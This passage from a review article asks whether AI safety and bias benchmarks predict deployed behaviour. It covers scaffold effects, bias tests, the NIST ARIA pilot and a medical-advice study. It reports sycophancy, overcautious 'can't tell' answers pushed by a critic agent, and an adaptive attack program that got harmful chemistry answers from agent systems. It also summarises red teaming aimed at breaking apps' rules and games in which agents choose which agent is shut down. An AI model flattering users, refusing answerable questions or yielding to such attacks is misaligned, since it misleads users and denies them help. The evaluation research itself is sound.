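| BBQ | 0 | −8 | −8 |
| TruthfulQA | +1 | +4 | −19 |
| Sycophancy | 0 | +2 | 0 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | −5 | 0 | +7 |

The multi-agent loss on BBQ came from questions where the passage does give the answer. Accuracy on these fell from 84.9% to 67.9%, probably because the critic, which looks for bias, pushed models towards "can't tell" answers. BBQ scores these as wrong, although excessive caution is a different problem from prejudice.

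### How map-reduce lost the answer options

Three of the four benchmarks are multiple choice, and map-reduce usually dropped the choices. Suppose a BBQ passage mentions two people, the question asks which of them is forgetful, and one option is "can't be determined". The model may reduce this to "Who is forgetful?" and pass it to another call without the options, and that call may name someone. If it does, the final call receives the wrong answer along with the original question and its options.

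Gringras traced 150 questions through the scaffold. Half had recognizable answer options, but only 8 of the 423 calls that answered the smaller questions contained any. In a further test on 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA, the scaffold passed the options to every call. Opus gave 189 safe answers when asked directly, 157 under map-reduce, and 186 under map-reduce with the options restored. Restoring the options recovered 40% to 91% of the loss for four models, but none for Llama 4. The new prompts also told the model to consider the options, which may have helped too.

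Much of the loss on these two benchmarks therefore seems to come from the test format, since a customer's ordinary question has no lettered options for the software to drop. But the same design could drop a detail that matters to the customer, such as an allergy mentioned in a recipe request, and a multiple-choice benchmark can't measure how often that happens.

Scaffolds with the same name can also have different effects. On 50 BBQ questions, DeepSeek's score fell 28 points with Gringras's own map-reduce scaffold. It fell 4 points with the version in LangChain, a toolkit for building AI products, which includes the original question in every call. Fifty questions is a small sample, but the 24-point gap is large enough to suggest that testers need the actual product, not just a description of its architecture.

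### Multiple choice and free answers

Changing the answer format affected scores more, on average, than using ReAct or multi-agent setups did. Five models answered the same questions both with answer options and in their own words. Without options, safety scores were 4.8 points higher on BBQ, 5.7 higher on TruthfulQA and 19.6 higher on sycophancy. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, were 9.2 points lower, so removing the options doesn't make every question easier.

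The format even changed which model looked best. On sycophancy, GPT-5.2 beat Opus by 57% to 42% with multiple-choice options, while Opus won by 75% to 60% without them. Some of this may come from the scoring, since a program reads a chosen letter but a language model has to judge free text. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) argues that in tests of dangerous knowledge, a multiple-choice score may not show whether a model would refuse in open conversation.

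### Small averages, large individual changes

Gringras also calculated how much of the variation in results each choice explained. The choice of benchmark explained 15.1%, the choice of model 1.5% and the type of scaffold 0.5%. The benchmark figure largely reflects differences in difficulty. With direct access, models passed 91% of the BBQ questions but only 34% of those on sycophancy. A buyer chooses a model and a scaffold, not how hard the questions are, so the scaffold figure is better compared with the model figure than with the benchmark figure.

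An average effect can also be small because large effects cancel out. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce changed the overall score by 0.4 points, but its effect varied widely between models.

| Model | Resisted agreeing, direct access | Resisted agreeing, map-reduce | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
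| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| Llama 4 | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |

Opus was the least sycophantic model when tested alone, but it ranked third of five inside this scaffold. One possible reason is that Opus's smaller questions repeated the user's politics, values or opinions in about half of cases, compared with a quarter for Llama 4. Both models agreed with the user more often when the smaller questions repeated these details. Gringras looked for this pattern only after seeing the results, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

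The scaffolds in this study were also simple defaults, without web search or specialist tools. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (Lee, Sriram and Erichson, 2026) tested five scientific agent systems with 50 harmful chemistry requests and found some much larger effects. GPT-5.2 alone gave a harmful answer to 2% of the requests in at least one of three tries, compared with 2% to 72% inside the five systems. The newer GPT-6 Luna showed no increase on these direct requests, but a fixed list of them would have missed its weakness to an attack program that kept rewording its requests in response to the model's answers. That program's success rate was 2% against the model alone and between 8% and 30% inside the systems.

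Scaffolds can also change a model's ability. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds on a benchmark of general office and research tasks, and the choice of scaffold changed one model's accuracy by up to 28 points. Testing a model alone may therefore give misleading results about both whether a system will attempt something harmful and whether it could succeed.

### How far a ranking generalizes

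A buyer who wants a single safety score for each model needs the differences between models to hold up across benchmarks and scaffolds. The generalizability coefficient, which comes from educational testing, estimates whether they do. If model A beats model B by ten points on every benchmark, the coefficient is close to 1, because other benchmarks of the same sort would probably show the same gap. If A leads by ten points on half of them and trails by ten on the rest, it is close to 0, and any gap in the average is an accident of which benchmarks the tester chose. The formula is

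G = V(models) / (V(models) + V(reordering))

V(models) is the variance due to stable differences between models. V(reordering) is the variance due to conditions that favour some models over others, and it shrinks as testers average over more conditions. A benchmark that is equally hard for every model doesn't lower the coefficient, because only effects that change the models' order count as error in a ranking (*How many prompts, models, and runs?*, 2026). The 15.1% of variation that benchmark choice explained is therefore not in itself a problem for rankings. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) gives 0.8 as the conventional threshold for reliability.

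Gringras obtained a coefficient of 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. The estimate suggests that only about a quarter of the variance in the models' average scores reflects stable differences between them. But the interval runs from no reliability to above the usual threshold, so the study can't establish whether the ranking is reliable. The interval is so wide mainly because the calculation used only five models. It left out Gemini, which had no valid sycophancy results because an older version had answered those questions by mistake. As Anand points out, the precision of V(models) depends on the number of systems, so asking the same five models thousands more questions would help very little.

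The estimate is also unstable. Gringras first reported it as 0.000, using all 62,808 answers collected, and concluded that safety rankings "reverse completely across benchmarks". Removing the faulty records, about 4% of the total, raised it to 0.251. Leaving out the sycophancy benchmark gives 0.58, and using a statistical method that can include Gemini gives 0.37. These figures don't show that safety rankings are useless, but a company that wants to base a release decision on one average score needs evidence that the score is reliable, and this study doesn't provide it.

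### Rules for groups of agents

When several agents work together, the deployment software also sets the rules between them. Chen (2026), in *Institutional Red-Teaming*, studied rules about who bears the loss when a group fails, such as which agent gets shut down. In one game, three agents running on the same model hold a total of 12 units of resources and have three rounds to contribute enough to reach a target. If they fall short, a rule decides which of them is eliminated.

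Chen combined 19 ways of dividing the resources with 12 targets, giving 228 starting situations. Seven models played all of them under each of five rules, for a total of 33,924 games. Within each model, changing only the rule moved the average share of agents eliminated by 22 to 58 percentage points. The table gives that share for three of the models.

| Whom the rule eliminates | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.1 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
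|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody until the end, then everyone | 41% | 23% | 0% |
| A random agent | 16% | 40% | 21% |
| An agent chosen by vote | 18% | 76% | 47% |
| The agent with the least | 48% | 71% | 46% |
| The agent with the most | 9% | 37% | 58% |

Eliminating the richest agent was the safest rule for Gemini 3 Pro and the most dangerous for Claude Haiku 4.5, so a developer who tested it with one model and then switched to the other would have misjudged the rule's safety.

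A single sentence in the rules accounted for much of the poorest agent's risk of elimination. In one-round games with GPT-5.1, that agent was eliminated in 81% of games when the rules said the poorest would be. When Chen deleted that sentence and left the payoffs unchanged, the figure fell to 22%. Even without the sentence, it rose to 65% over three rounds, as agents worked out the hidden rule from the first elimination.

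Chen concludes that the testing procedure transfers to a new deployment but the numbers do not. In this procedure, the developer keeps the agents and the task fixed, varies one rule, and approves the rule only if the rates of collapse and exploitation stay below limits set in advance. The developer repeats the test whenever the model, prompt, resources or rules change. The game results support only the claim about the numbers, which differed greatly between models. One broader finding did hold across all seven models, since eliminating the poorest agent was never clearly the safest rule in any of the 228 situations.

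The study doesn't test the claim that its procedure transfers. Developers can rerun the steps elsewhere, but Chen didn't apply them to a real deployment and check whether the approved rules worked safely there. Although the study is described as "red-teaming", it covers a fixed grid of situations and doesn't search for attacks. It is useful for showing how to isolate the effect of a rule, but it can't show how well adversarial findings predict later failures.

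### From changed scores to better predictions

There is good evidence that context changes scores. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) gives a further reason to expect this, because written test scenarios tend to highlight the morally important details, while real tasks often don't. But this evidence doesn't show that context-specific tests are better at predicting what happens after release, since neither Gringras nor Chen measured any outcome after release. Gringras compared benchmark scores with other benchmark scores, and Chen compared games with other games.

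Context can also change every score without changing which model is safest. If a scaffold lowers every model's score by seven points, a buyer who tested the models without it would still choose the right one. Starace cites research on model abilities in 33 scaffolds, where absolute scores became harder to predict but the models' ranking stayed stable. The sycophancy results show that the ranking can change too, and how often it does has to be measured. A tailored test can also get the context wrong. Someone who tested Gringras's version of map-reduce in place of LangChain's would have found a large drop in BBQ scores that the real software mostly avoids.

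Tailored tests are also often small, and a small test can be less accurate than a large one run in the wrong setting. Suppose a product fails on 4% of requests in use, but a general benchmark of 2,600 prompts would put the rate at about 6% because it leaves out the scaffold. A tailored test with prompts drawn at random from real use avoids that bias. But with only 50 prompts, its typical error is about 2.8 percentage points, compared with 2.1 for the benchmark. The tailored test would need around 90 prompts to be more accurate.

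The number of prompts a tailored test needs to beat the benchmark depends on how much the scaffold shifts the failure rate. A shift of 0.8 points, the size of ReAct's average effect, would require about 470 prompts. About eight would be enough for Opus's sycophancy score under map-reduce, which shifted by 16.8 points.

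## Gender bias in short tests and in realistic writing tasks

Gringras kept the benchmark questions and changed the software around each model, whereas *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2025) changed the task. It compared a short test of gender bias with how the same models behaved when writing bedtime stories, profiles of imaginary customers, and exercises for people learning English. The study, which first appeared in 2024, was an early direct test of whether a general benchmark predicts behaviour in realistic use. The short test did no better than chance at identifying the least biased model. But results also differed between the realistic tasks, so a test tailored to one of them would have been a poor guide to the others.

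### One short test and three writing tasks

All the tests concern the link between gender and jobs, and use the same 40 occupations, 20 with mostly female workers and 20 with mostly male ones. In the short test, the model receives a fragment such as "accountant is", and the researchers record the probability it assigns to each possible next word. They add up the probabilities of eleven male words, such as "his" and "boy", and of eleven female words, then scale the two sums to total 1.

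The three writing tasks are a bedtime story about a child who grows up to have a given job, a persona (a short character sketch of the kind designers use to picture their customers), and a very short paragraph about someone with that job, for a learner of English. Most models wrote 30 texts for each job and task. A text counts as male if more than half of its gendered pronouns are male, and as female otherwise.

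Lum and colleagues calculated three scores for every test. The table shows how each score is calculated and what two hypothetical models would score. One model always assigns a job to the gender that mostly holds it, and the other writes only about women.

| Score | Calculation for each job, averaged over all 40 | Always follows the stereotype | Writes only about women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | Gap between the male and female shares, ignoring its direction | 1 | 1 |
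| Skew | Male share minus female share | 0 | −1 |
| Stereotype | Share that fits the stereotype minus share that goes against it | 1 | 0 |

The lowest skew score counts as the least biased, even if it is negative, so a model that never wrote about men would score best. This is a problem for anyone reusing the scores, because newer models lean heavily toward writing about women. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) examined model-written stories about 106 occupations. Women made up over 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, while men made up over 80% in only five.

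### Picking the least biased model

The researchers ran the short test on three sizes of Meta's Llama-2 and four of Google's Flan-PaLM. They ran only the writing tasks on GPT-4 and Mixtral because they couldn't get next-word probabilities from those models.

A company using the short test to choose the least biased Llama-2 model would pick 13B, the middle of three sizes, which came out best on all three scores. On three writing tasks with three scores each, 13B was the least biased in three of the nine comparisons, the same as picking a size at random would achieve on average. In the version that Lum and colleagues posted in 2024, which used a different short test for the stereotype score, 13B was best in only two of the nine.

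Neither count is strong evidence on its own. If the nine checks were independent, a short test that picked the right model half the time would get three or fewer right in about a quarter of such studies. The checks overlap because they all involve the same three models, so they contain less information than nine independent checks would. When the choice was among all seven models, the short test's picks matched none of the nine writing results, but random picks would also miss all nine about a quarter of the time.

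The full rankings use more of the data. The table gives the rank correlation between the short test and each writing task across the seven models.

| Writing task | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| Personas | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| English exercises | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

The rank correlations average 0.12. With only seven models, a correlation has to reach about 0.79 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and none of these comes close. The data give a buyer no reason to trust the short test, but they don't prove that it is worthless, because a moderately useful test could also have produced this table with so few models.

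Part of the problem is that the short test is unstable. Lum and colleagues reworded every prompt in ten ways for the Llama-2 models, and scores varied significantly more between wordings on the short test than on each writing task. If a model's score depends on whether the fragment ends in "is" or "is for", it can't be expected to agree closely with a score from a bedtime story.

### Disagreement among the realistic tasks

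The nine models' rankings on the three writing tasks were only weakly correlated, even though the tasks share a subject, a list of jobs and a scoring rule, and all ask for ordinary prose. Averaged over the three scores, the rank correlation was 0.04 between stories and personas, 0.06 between stories and exercises, and 0.18 between personas and exercises. This suggests that tailoring alone does not make results generalize.

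The average of those three figures is 0.09, slightly below the short test's 0.12. The two averages cover slightly different sets of models, so the gap between them is not meaningful, but a writing task was no better than the short test at predicting another writing task. An educational publisher that carefully tested a model on bedtime stories would have learned almost nothing about which model to use for its language exercises. In multitrait-multimethod terms, several methods of measuring one supposed trait do not agree.

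The wording of the prompts may explain some of the disagreement between Lum and colleagues' tasks. The persona prompt asks for the person's gender and the exercise prompt asks for many pronouns, while the story prompt mentions neither. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, tested six open models and varied whether the prompts drew attention to gender or looked like test questions. Changing the framing changed the pronoun in roughly half of cases, usually towards "they" and away from "he". Nobody has checked whether this effect accounts for the disagreement between the tasks.

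Tailored results carried over to a limited extent. Rewording a request within one writing task changed the results less than rewording the short test did, so a test on bedtime stories gives some information about other requests for bedtime stories. However, results from some of the story prompts agreed only weakly with the rest, particularly when the prompt asked for a "nighttime tale" instead of a "bedtime story".

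The study also can't show that a tailored test predicts real use well, because Lum and colleagues used the writing tasks as the outcome to be predicted. They wrote the prompts themselves and didn't compare the results with stories that parents had requested. They warn that a teacher should not choose a model based on their exercise results, and they recommend that later studies use records of real conversations. They did not measure any effect on children or learners. The writing prompts are ordinary requests rather than attacks, so the study compares general with tailored testing but doesn't evaluate red teaming. It also covers only one kind of bias, two genders, and models now several generations old.

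### Which jobs, rather than which models

The short test looks more useful for a developer who has already chosen a model and wants to know which jobs it stereotypes most. Lum and colleagues ranked the 40 jobs by stereotype score within each Llama-2 model and compared the short test's rankings with those from the writing tasks. When they averaged over ten wordings of every prompt, the correlations were between 0.67 and 0.89 for personas and between 0.68 and 0.82 for exercises. For bedtime stories, the correlations were between −0.65 and −0.20, so jobs that were more stereotyped on the short test tended to be less stereotyped in stories.

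These figures need some caution, because the correlations for personas and exercises fell to between 0.01 and 0.24 when the researchers used ten wordings for one test and a single wording for the other. The drop is odd, since a single wording and the average of ten ought to give broadly similar rankings. Still, the high figures suggest that a test that is useless for choosing between models can help a developer decide where to look for problems within a single model.

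### Earlier work on bias in word associations

Doubts about short bias tests predate chatbots. Earlier language software represented each word as a list of numbers, and researchers could measure bias by checking whether, say, male words lay closer to career words than female words did. They called such measures intrinsic because they describe the word representations themselves. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) compared intrinsic measures with the bias of programs that worked out whom a pronoun referred to and programs that detected hate speech. They found positive correlations only in very restricted settings, and in many cases the correlation was negative or absent.

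The main objection to that result was that the two measures often concerned different biases. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with word lists taken from the applications' own tests. The correlation became moderate to high for pronouns, but hate speech still showed little or no correlation. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) started with an intrinsic measure that correlated strongly with bias in an application when both used the same dataset. When the intrinsic measure used a different dataset, the correlation disappeared, and one measure explained only 2.5% of the variation in the other.

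A short test can therefore predict bias in use when its content closely matches that use. Lum and colleagues' results suggest that matching the topic isn't enough, since their short test covered the same jobs and genders as the writing tasks. A test can also rank systems correctly and still understate the problem. In the 2024 reanalysis, word representations with an intrinsic bias of zero still led to an accuracy gap of around 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences.

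### Evidence from newer models

The most closely related later studies test parts of this study's claim, and most of them support it. None repeats the whole comparison on current models.

Bokkahalli Satish, Henter and Székely (2025), in *Do Bias Benchmarks Generalise?*, tested whether training a model to answer a bias test differently also changes its other behaviour. They trained three models that take spoken input to give particular answers on a multiple-choice test, for example always the answer that goes against the stereotype. One model, Qwen2-Audio, then gave that kind of answer at least 99% of the time on new questions from the same test. When the researchers trained it on a different multiple-choice test instead, its share of such answers on the first test went from 43% to 41% for female voices and from 50% to 59% for male ones. Training had modest and inconsistent effects on career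 advice, therapy, job interviews and stories, some of them in unintended directions. A developer who trains a model to pass a bias benchmark may therefore improve little besides the benchmark score.

*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) studied social class bias in eight recent models, using Chilean surnames. In one test, each model estimated how likely people with a given surname were to have attended prestigious schools and universities. In another, it scored otherwise identical applicants for jobs, university places, fellowships and legal aid. Gemini 3.6 Flash gave elite surnames 62 more points out of 100 than common ones on the first test, but the surname made practically no difference to its decisions. Across the models, the correlation between the two tests was 0.20, which is indistinguishable from zero with eight models. The first test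 also had little to predict, because the effect on decisions was negligible in five of the eight models, by a limit set in advance. In this case, a buyer who relied on the association test would have overestimated the bias in the models' decisions.

A short test can also miss bias that appears in more realistic tasks. In *When the Top Answer Decides*, Havinga (2026) tested six models built to make quick decisions for other software. On BBQ gender questions that don't contain enough information to answer, a model called Jev never chose either person, which is a perfect result. But on yes-or-no decisions about matters such as loans and visas, Jev and four of the other models significantly favoured women over otherwise identical men. The effect was small, at most 1.5 percentage points in any model.

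Other recent work also finds that measured bias depends on the task. *Redirected, Not Removed* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4-mini picked the stereotyped option in every decision-making question it answered, but in only 57% of sentence completions. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) tested models with questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality that psychologists had designed for people. The models' scores correlated weakly or negatively with their behaviour in related tasks.

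Some findings about a single use, however, hold across models. In *Once Upon a Bias*, Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026) collected almost 63,000 bedtime stories from 16 models, using prompts that differed only in whether the listener was a daughter or a son. Stories for sons contained 8.5% more words about agency, such as ambition and achievement, and 6.7% fewer about warmth and relationships. The balance shifted in the same direction in all 15 models with enough usable stories, though in one the shift was too small to be certain. A parent could therefore reasonably expect this pattern from a model outside the study. The result would help much less in choosing a model, since nearly all of them had the same fault.

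How well a bias score generalizes to other settings may differ between models. *Contextual StereoSet* (2026) put items from a well-known stereotype benchmark into different settings and gave them to 13 models. When the intended audience changed, some models' scores stayed stable while others moved by 13 percentage points. A developer can check this before release by repeating a test in several of the settings where people will use the product. If the scores barely change, the developer has some reason to extend the result to similar settings, but if they vary widely, each use needs its own test.

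## The NIST pilot: fixed prompts, red teamers and ordinary users

Lum and colleagues had to invent stories and exercises to stand in for real use, whereas the US standards institute NIST had ordinary people use AI applications. NIST also tested the same applications with fixed prompts and red teamers. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports on this pilot, for which five organizations submitted seven applications. In all three examples that NIST published, the red team's score was closer to the score from ordinary use than the fixed prompts' score was. This is weak evidence for red teaming, because the pattern partly disappears when the comparison uses only the questions that all three tests share.

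### Three tasks and three kinds of test

Each application was a chatbot that had to help with at least one of three everyday tasks. *The NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) explains that these harmless tasks stand in for more serious risks. For instance, a chatbot has to withhold the ending of a television series much as it would withhold private data.

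| Task | Main failure | Risk it stands in for | Fixed prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television | Revealing a spoiler | Leaks of private or dangerous information | 3, about the series *Friends* |
| Meals | Ignoring a diet, allergy or other preference | Worse service for some groups of people | 8, about hamburgers and hot dogs for 4 July |
| Travel | Confidently stating something false | Confident falsehoods in general | 5, about a trip to Baltimore |

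An application also failed if it withheld information that it was allowed to give.

NIST (2025) lists in full the fixed prompts, which were a short check that each application worked as its makers claimed. The television script rules out spoilers beyond a certain episode of *Friends*, then asks about two characters' love interests. The scripts did not adapt to the replies. For example, two of the meal prompts begin "Actually, this is what I meant", regardless of what the application had just written.

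The red teamers could adapt their prompts, and NIST told them to break the applications' rules, for example by getting the travel planner to give driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu. The exercise ran in September and October 2024 and was open to any US resident aged 18 or over. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that 457 people enrolled.

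The third test was a field test, in which ordinary people use a system for its normal purpose. NIST planned to recruit federal government volunteers for it. Participants chose their own series, meal or trip and chatted until they felt they had the information they needed.

### How answers became scores

Seven annotators reviewed 508 conversations and answered set questions about them, such as whether the application had broken a rule or given out-of-date information. In the larger of two sets of labels, they considered whether the application had broken a rule in 741 cases and couldn't tell in 111 of them. Red teamers and field testers also filled in questionnaires after each task.

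*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) describes how NIST calculated its example scores from 196 annotated sessions and from questionnaires completed by 51 red teamers and 19 field testers.

1. NIST converted every answer to a number from 0 to 10, where a higher number means more risk. Most of the published questionnaire figures fit a simple rule, in which each step away from the best answer on a seven-point scale adds 1.67.
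2. It averaged the answers to each question and then averaged across questions, keeping annotators and testers separate. For the field testers' questionnaires it used medians.
3. It averaged the annotators' result and the testers' result to get one score for each kind of test. The fixed prompts have only an annotators' result, because an engineer ran them with a script.
4. It took the highest of the three scores as the application's overall risk.

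In the television field test, for example, the annotators' result was 3.58 and the testers' result was 5.00, so the field score is 4.29.

NIST calls the outcome a "validity and reliability" risk score, and much of it measures quality rather than harm. An application gets a worse score for stilted dialogue or superfluous information as well as for breaking a rule. After testing ended, NIST decided which questions would count towards the score, whereas Gringras published an analysis plan before collecting any data.

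### Which test came closer to ordinary use

NIST published scores for three of the seven applications, one for each task.

| Application | Fixed prompts | Red team | Field test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

In every row, the red-team score is closer to the field score than the fixed-prompt score is, with gaps of 0.52, 0.74 and 0.59 points compared with 1.64, 2.00 and 3.50. These gaps are calculated from NIST's table, and NIST doesn't report the comparison as a finding.

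Three examples can't establish much. If the two tests were equally likely to be closer to the field score, there would be a one in eight chance that the red team was closer all three times. Guessing 3 for every application, without any testing, would also have been closer than the fixed prompts all three times, as would any other constant guess between 2.3 and 3.9. The guess of 3 differs from the field scores by 0.71 points on average, compared with 0.62 for the red team. The guess has the benefit of hindsight, but it shows that a score can be close to the field results without containing any information about the particular application.

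Ranking the applications by risk would be a better check of predictive validity, but the pilot's scores can't support it. NIST warns that comparisons between the applications are not meaningful, because each has a different task and the scores take no account of measurement uncertainty. The red team did rank the three applications in the same order as testing with ordinary users, with the television guide riskiest and the travel planner safest, while the meal planner scored riskiest on the fixed prompts. But a random order of three would match one time in six.

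### The same questions for every test

The three tests also used different questions. Annotators answered five questions about every conversation: whether the application worked as claimed, whether it addressed the request, whether it broke a rule, whether its information was out of date and whether the user would be dissatisfied. Only the red-team and field scores also include answers to further annotator questions and to the testers' own questionnaires. The next table shows the gaps, recalculated from NIST's figures in three ways. Each cell gives the red team's distance from the field result, then the fixed prompts' distance.

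| Basis of comparison | Travel | Television | Meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of the annotators' answers | 0.46 and 2.34 | 0.17 and 1.29 | 0.18 and 2.74 |
| The five shared questions | 0.90 and 1.41 | 0.86 and 0.59 | 0.57 and 3.46 |
| Rule-breaking alone | 0.45 and 0.42 | 2.14 and 1.74 | 1.74 and 2.83 |

The red team looks even better on all of the annotators' answers than on the full scores. On only the five shared questions, it is closer for two of the three applications. On rule-breaking, the question nearest to a safety failure, the fixed prompts are closer for two of the three, though the difference for the travel planner is tiny.

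Some of the extra questions made the red-team and field scores more alike. Annotators' scores for low-value information were 4.69 for all three applications in the red-team sessions, and 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42 in the field test. Their scores for failing to meet the user's main requests were all between 3.24 and 3.37 in both tests. Such similar scores would be surprising for three products doing different tasks, and annotators made only 65 judgements of this type, compared with 964 about risk. Whatever the cause, these near-constant scores don't show that the red team predicted the field results. The annotators' overall scores range only from 3.52 to 3.75 in the red-team sessions and from 3.06 to 3.58 in the field test, but from 0.72 to 6.30 for the fixed prompts.

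The fixed prompts' scores probably also vary more because there were so few prompts. One bad answer in a three-prompt script can change the result much more than one bad session among dozens. A small sample therefore tends to land further from the field score, even if its prompts are just as realistic. NIST would have needed to run as many fixed-prompt conversations as red-team conversations to find out whether adapting to the replies helps.

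The use of medians doesn't explain the red team's advantage. If the field testers' questionnaires are scored with means too, the television guide's field score falls from 4.29 to 3.46, and the red team's scores are even closer to all three field scores.

### What went wrong with the meal planner

The meal planner shows the largest gap in the examples, scoring 6.30 on fixed prompts and 2.80 in the field. Greenberg and colleagues note that the high score is based on small samples and suggest three explanations. Users may have missed problems that annotators spotted, the application may handle automated prompts poorly, or the prompts may not resemble the way people plan meals.

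Missed problems can't explain most of the gap, because annotators also read the field conversations. On the five shared questions, they gave the meal planner 2.84 in the field and 6.30 on the fixed prompts. The widest difference was on whether the application worked as claimed, where it scored 1.88 in the field and 9.00 on the fixed prompts. In the scripted sessions, the planner seems to have failed at something basic that field testers seldom ran into. The script may be part of the reason, since it repeats a request for hamburgers and hot dogs with a new condition each time, including nut allergies, a $50 budget and meat that is "the more raw, the better".

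The 6.30 may still reflect a real risk. Some customers do have several dietary restrictions and send abrupt requests, and the 19 volunteers may not have included any of them. Without the fixed prompts, the meal planner's overall risk score would have been 3.39.

### Fixed and adaptive tests of the same task

The pilot can't show whether tailored tests beat general ones, because all three tests were tailored. NIST wrote the fixed prompts for the task, and these questions about *Friends* have little in common with a general benchmark like HarmBench. The pilot compares a short set of fixed prompts with people who could adapt to the application's responses.

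NIST didn't intend the red team to forecast ordinary use either. *Draft NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus et al., 2024) suggests that red-team conversations could represent adversarial use and field conversations innocent use. The rule-breaking scores fit that division, since the red team's were higher than the field test's for all three applications (3.87 against 3.42 for travel, 5.40 against 3.26 for television and 4.24 against 2.50 for meals). Red teamers should find more failures than ordinary users encounter, so equal scores would suggest that the red team hadn't tried very hard.

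### Field testing as a standard of comparison

Most of the studies so far compared one set of test questions with another. A field test is a better standard because the users decide what to ask. In *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document*, Schwartz, Waters and colleagues (2024) argue that estimates of AI risk are difficult to check without detailed information about which risks materialize, how and for whom. They also point out that the effect of a harmful output depends on whether a person sees it, how they understand it and whether they act on it.

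The pilot's field test covers only part of that sequence. NIST used a questionnaire to ask people how likely they were to cook the meal or take the trip, but didn't plan to check whether they did. Volunteers with an assigned task may also take less care than someone with a real allergy, and medical studies can get closer to real use by working with patients. NIST describes the setting in its plan as "pseudo-real world conditions".

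Field testers can also be poor judges of safety. When the questionnaire asked whether the television guide had revealed spoilers, at least half the testers strongly disagreed, for a score of 0. Annotators who read the field conversations gave the guide 3.26 for rule-breaking. A person who hasn't seen a series may not realize that a plot detail is a spoiler, just as a patient may not notice a wrong dose. The guide's high field score came largely from other complaints, since testers gave it a middling 5.00 for being unhelpful, incomplete and dissatisfying. An application that avoids spoilers by revealing very little could get the same score, so the field score is a misleading measure of harm for this product.

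Nineteen people are also too few to find uncommon failures reliably. If an application gave a dangerous answer to one user in twenty, there would be a 38% chance that none of the 19 would receive one.

### What a larger version would need

Seven applications across three tasks are too few for a useful ranking. A study that could settle the question would need many applications for the same task. For example, researchers would need about 30 meal-planning applications to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 between a test and the field results, and even more to show that one kind of test predicts those results better than another.

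Separating the effect of tailoring from the effect of attacking would also require testing each application in at least four ways before the field test: with a general benchmark, fixed prompts for the task, standard attacks that work on any chatbot, and live attacks on that product. Annotators should answer the same questions about every conversation, ideally without knowing which test it came from. A failure that affects one user in a hundred would appear about 20 times in a field test with 2,000 people. Records of complaints and failures after release would be an even better outcome measure than the field test.

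NIST plans some of these improvements. It wants to measure the uncertainty in its scores, consider giving some questions more weight, and, before testing starts, match the questions to the property it is measuring. It also planned to publish anonymized conversations after each evaluation, which would let outsiders score all three tests on the same questions.

The full evaluation appears to be well behind schedule. In August 2024, Schwartz and colleagues scheduled it for spring 2025 and expected hundreds of red teamers and thousands of field testers once the programme was fully running. The resources page of NIST's *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI* lists only material from the pilot. NIST's later *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual* (September 2026) explains how to plan such evaluations but does not report a second one. In July, NIST (2026) launched a separate programme that tests models on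 hidden datasets, which keeps developers from training on the answers. This programme is closer to the fixed-prompt part of the pilot than to the field test.

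## Medical advice: exam questions, red teams and real users

The NIST pilot relied on annotators' opinions of what users had received. Medicine allows a firmer check because doctors can agree in advance on what a person with given symptoms should do. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) compared three language models working alone with members of the public who consulted the same models. The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but the people who consulted them did so in fewer than 34.5%. Those people also did worse than a control group who used whatever they normally would at home, mostly search engines and health websites.

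### The Oxford experiment

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, with causes ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and revised each one until they agreed on the right course of action. They chose from five options, with self-care at one end and calling an ambulance at the other. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions each scenario should bring to mind. Between August and October 2024, the Oxford team randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or the control group, and collected 600 responses from each group.

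The models alone gave the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using them chose it less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group. Most people in every group chose wrongly, and they tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

The order of the models also changed between the test of the model alone and the final result.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when alone | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant | Relevant conditions each participant then listed (95% interval) |
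|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 0.42 to 0.54 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 0.39 to 0.50 |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 0.34 to 0.43 |
| Control group | – | – | 0.55 to 0.67 |

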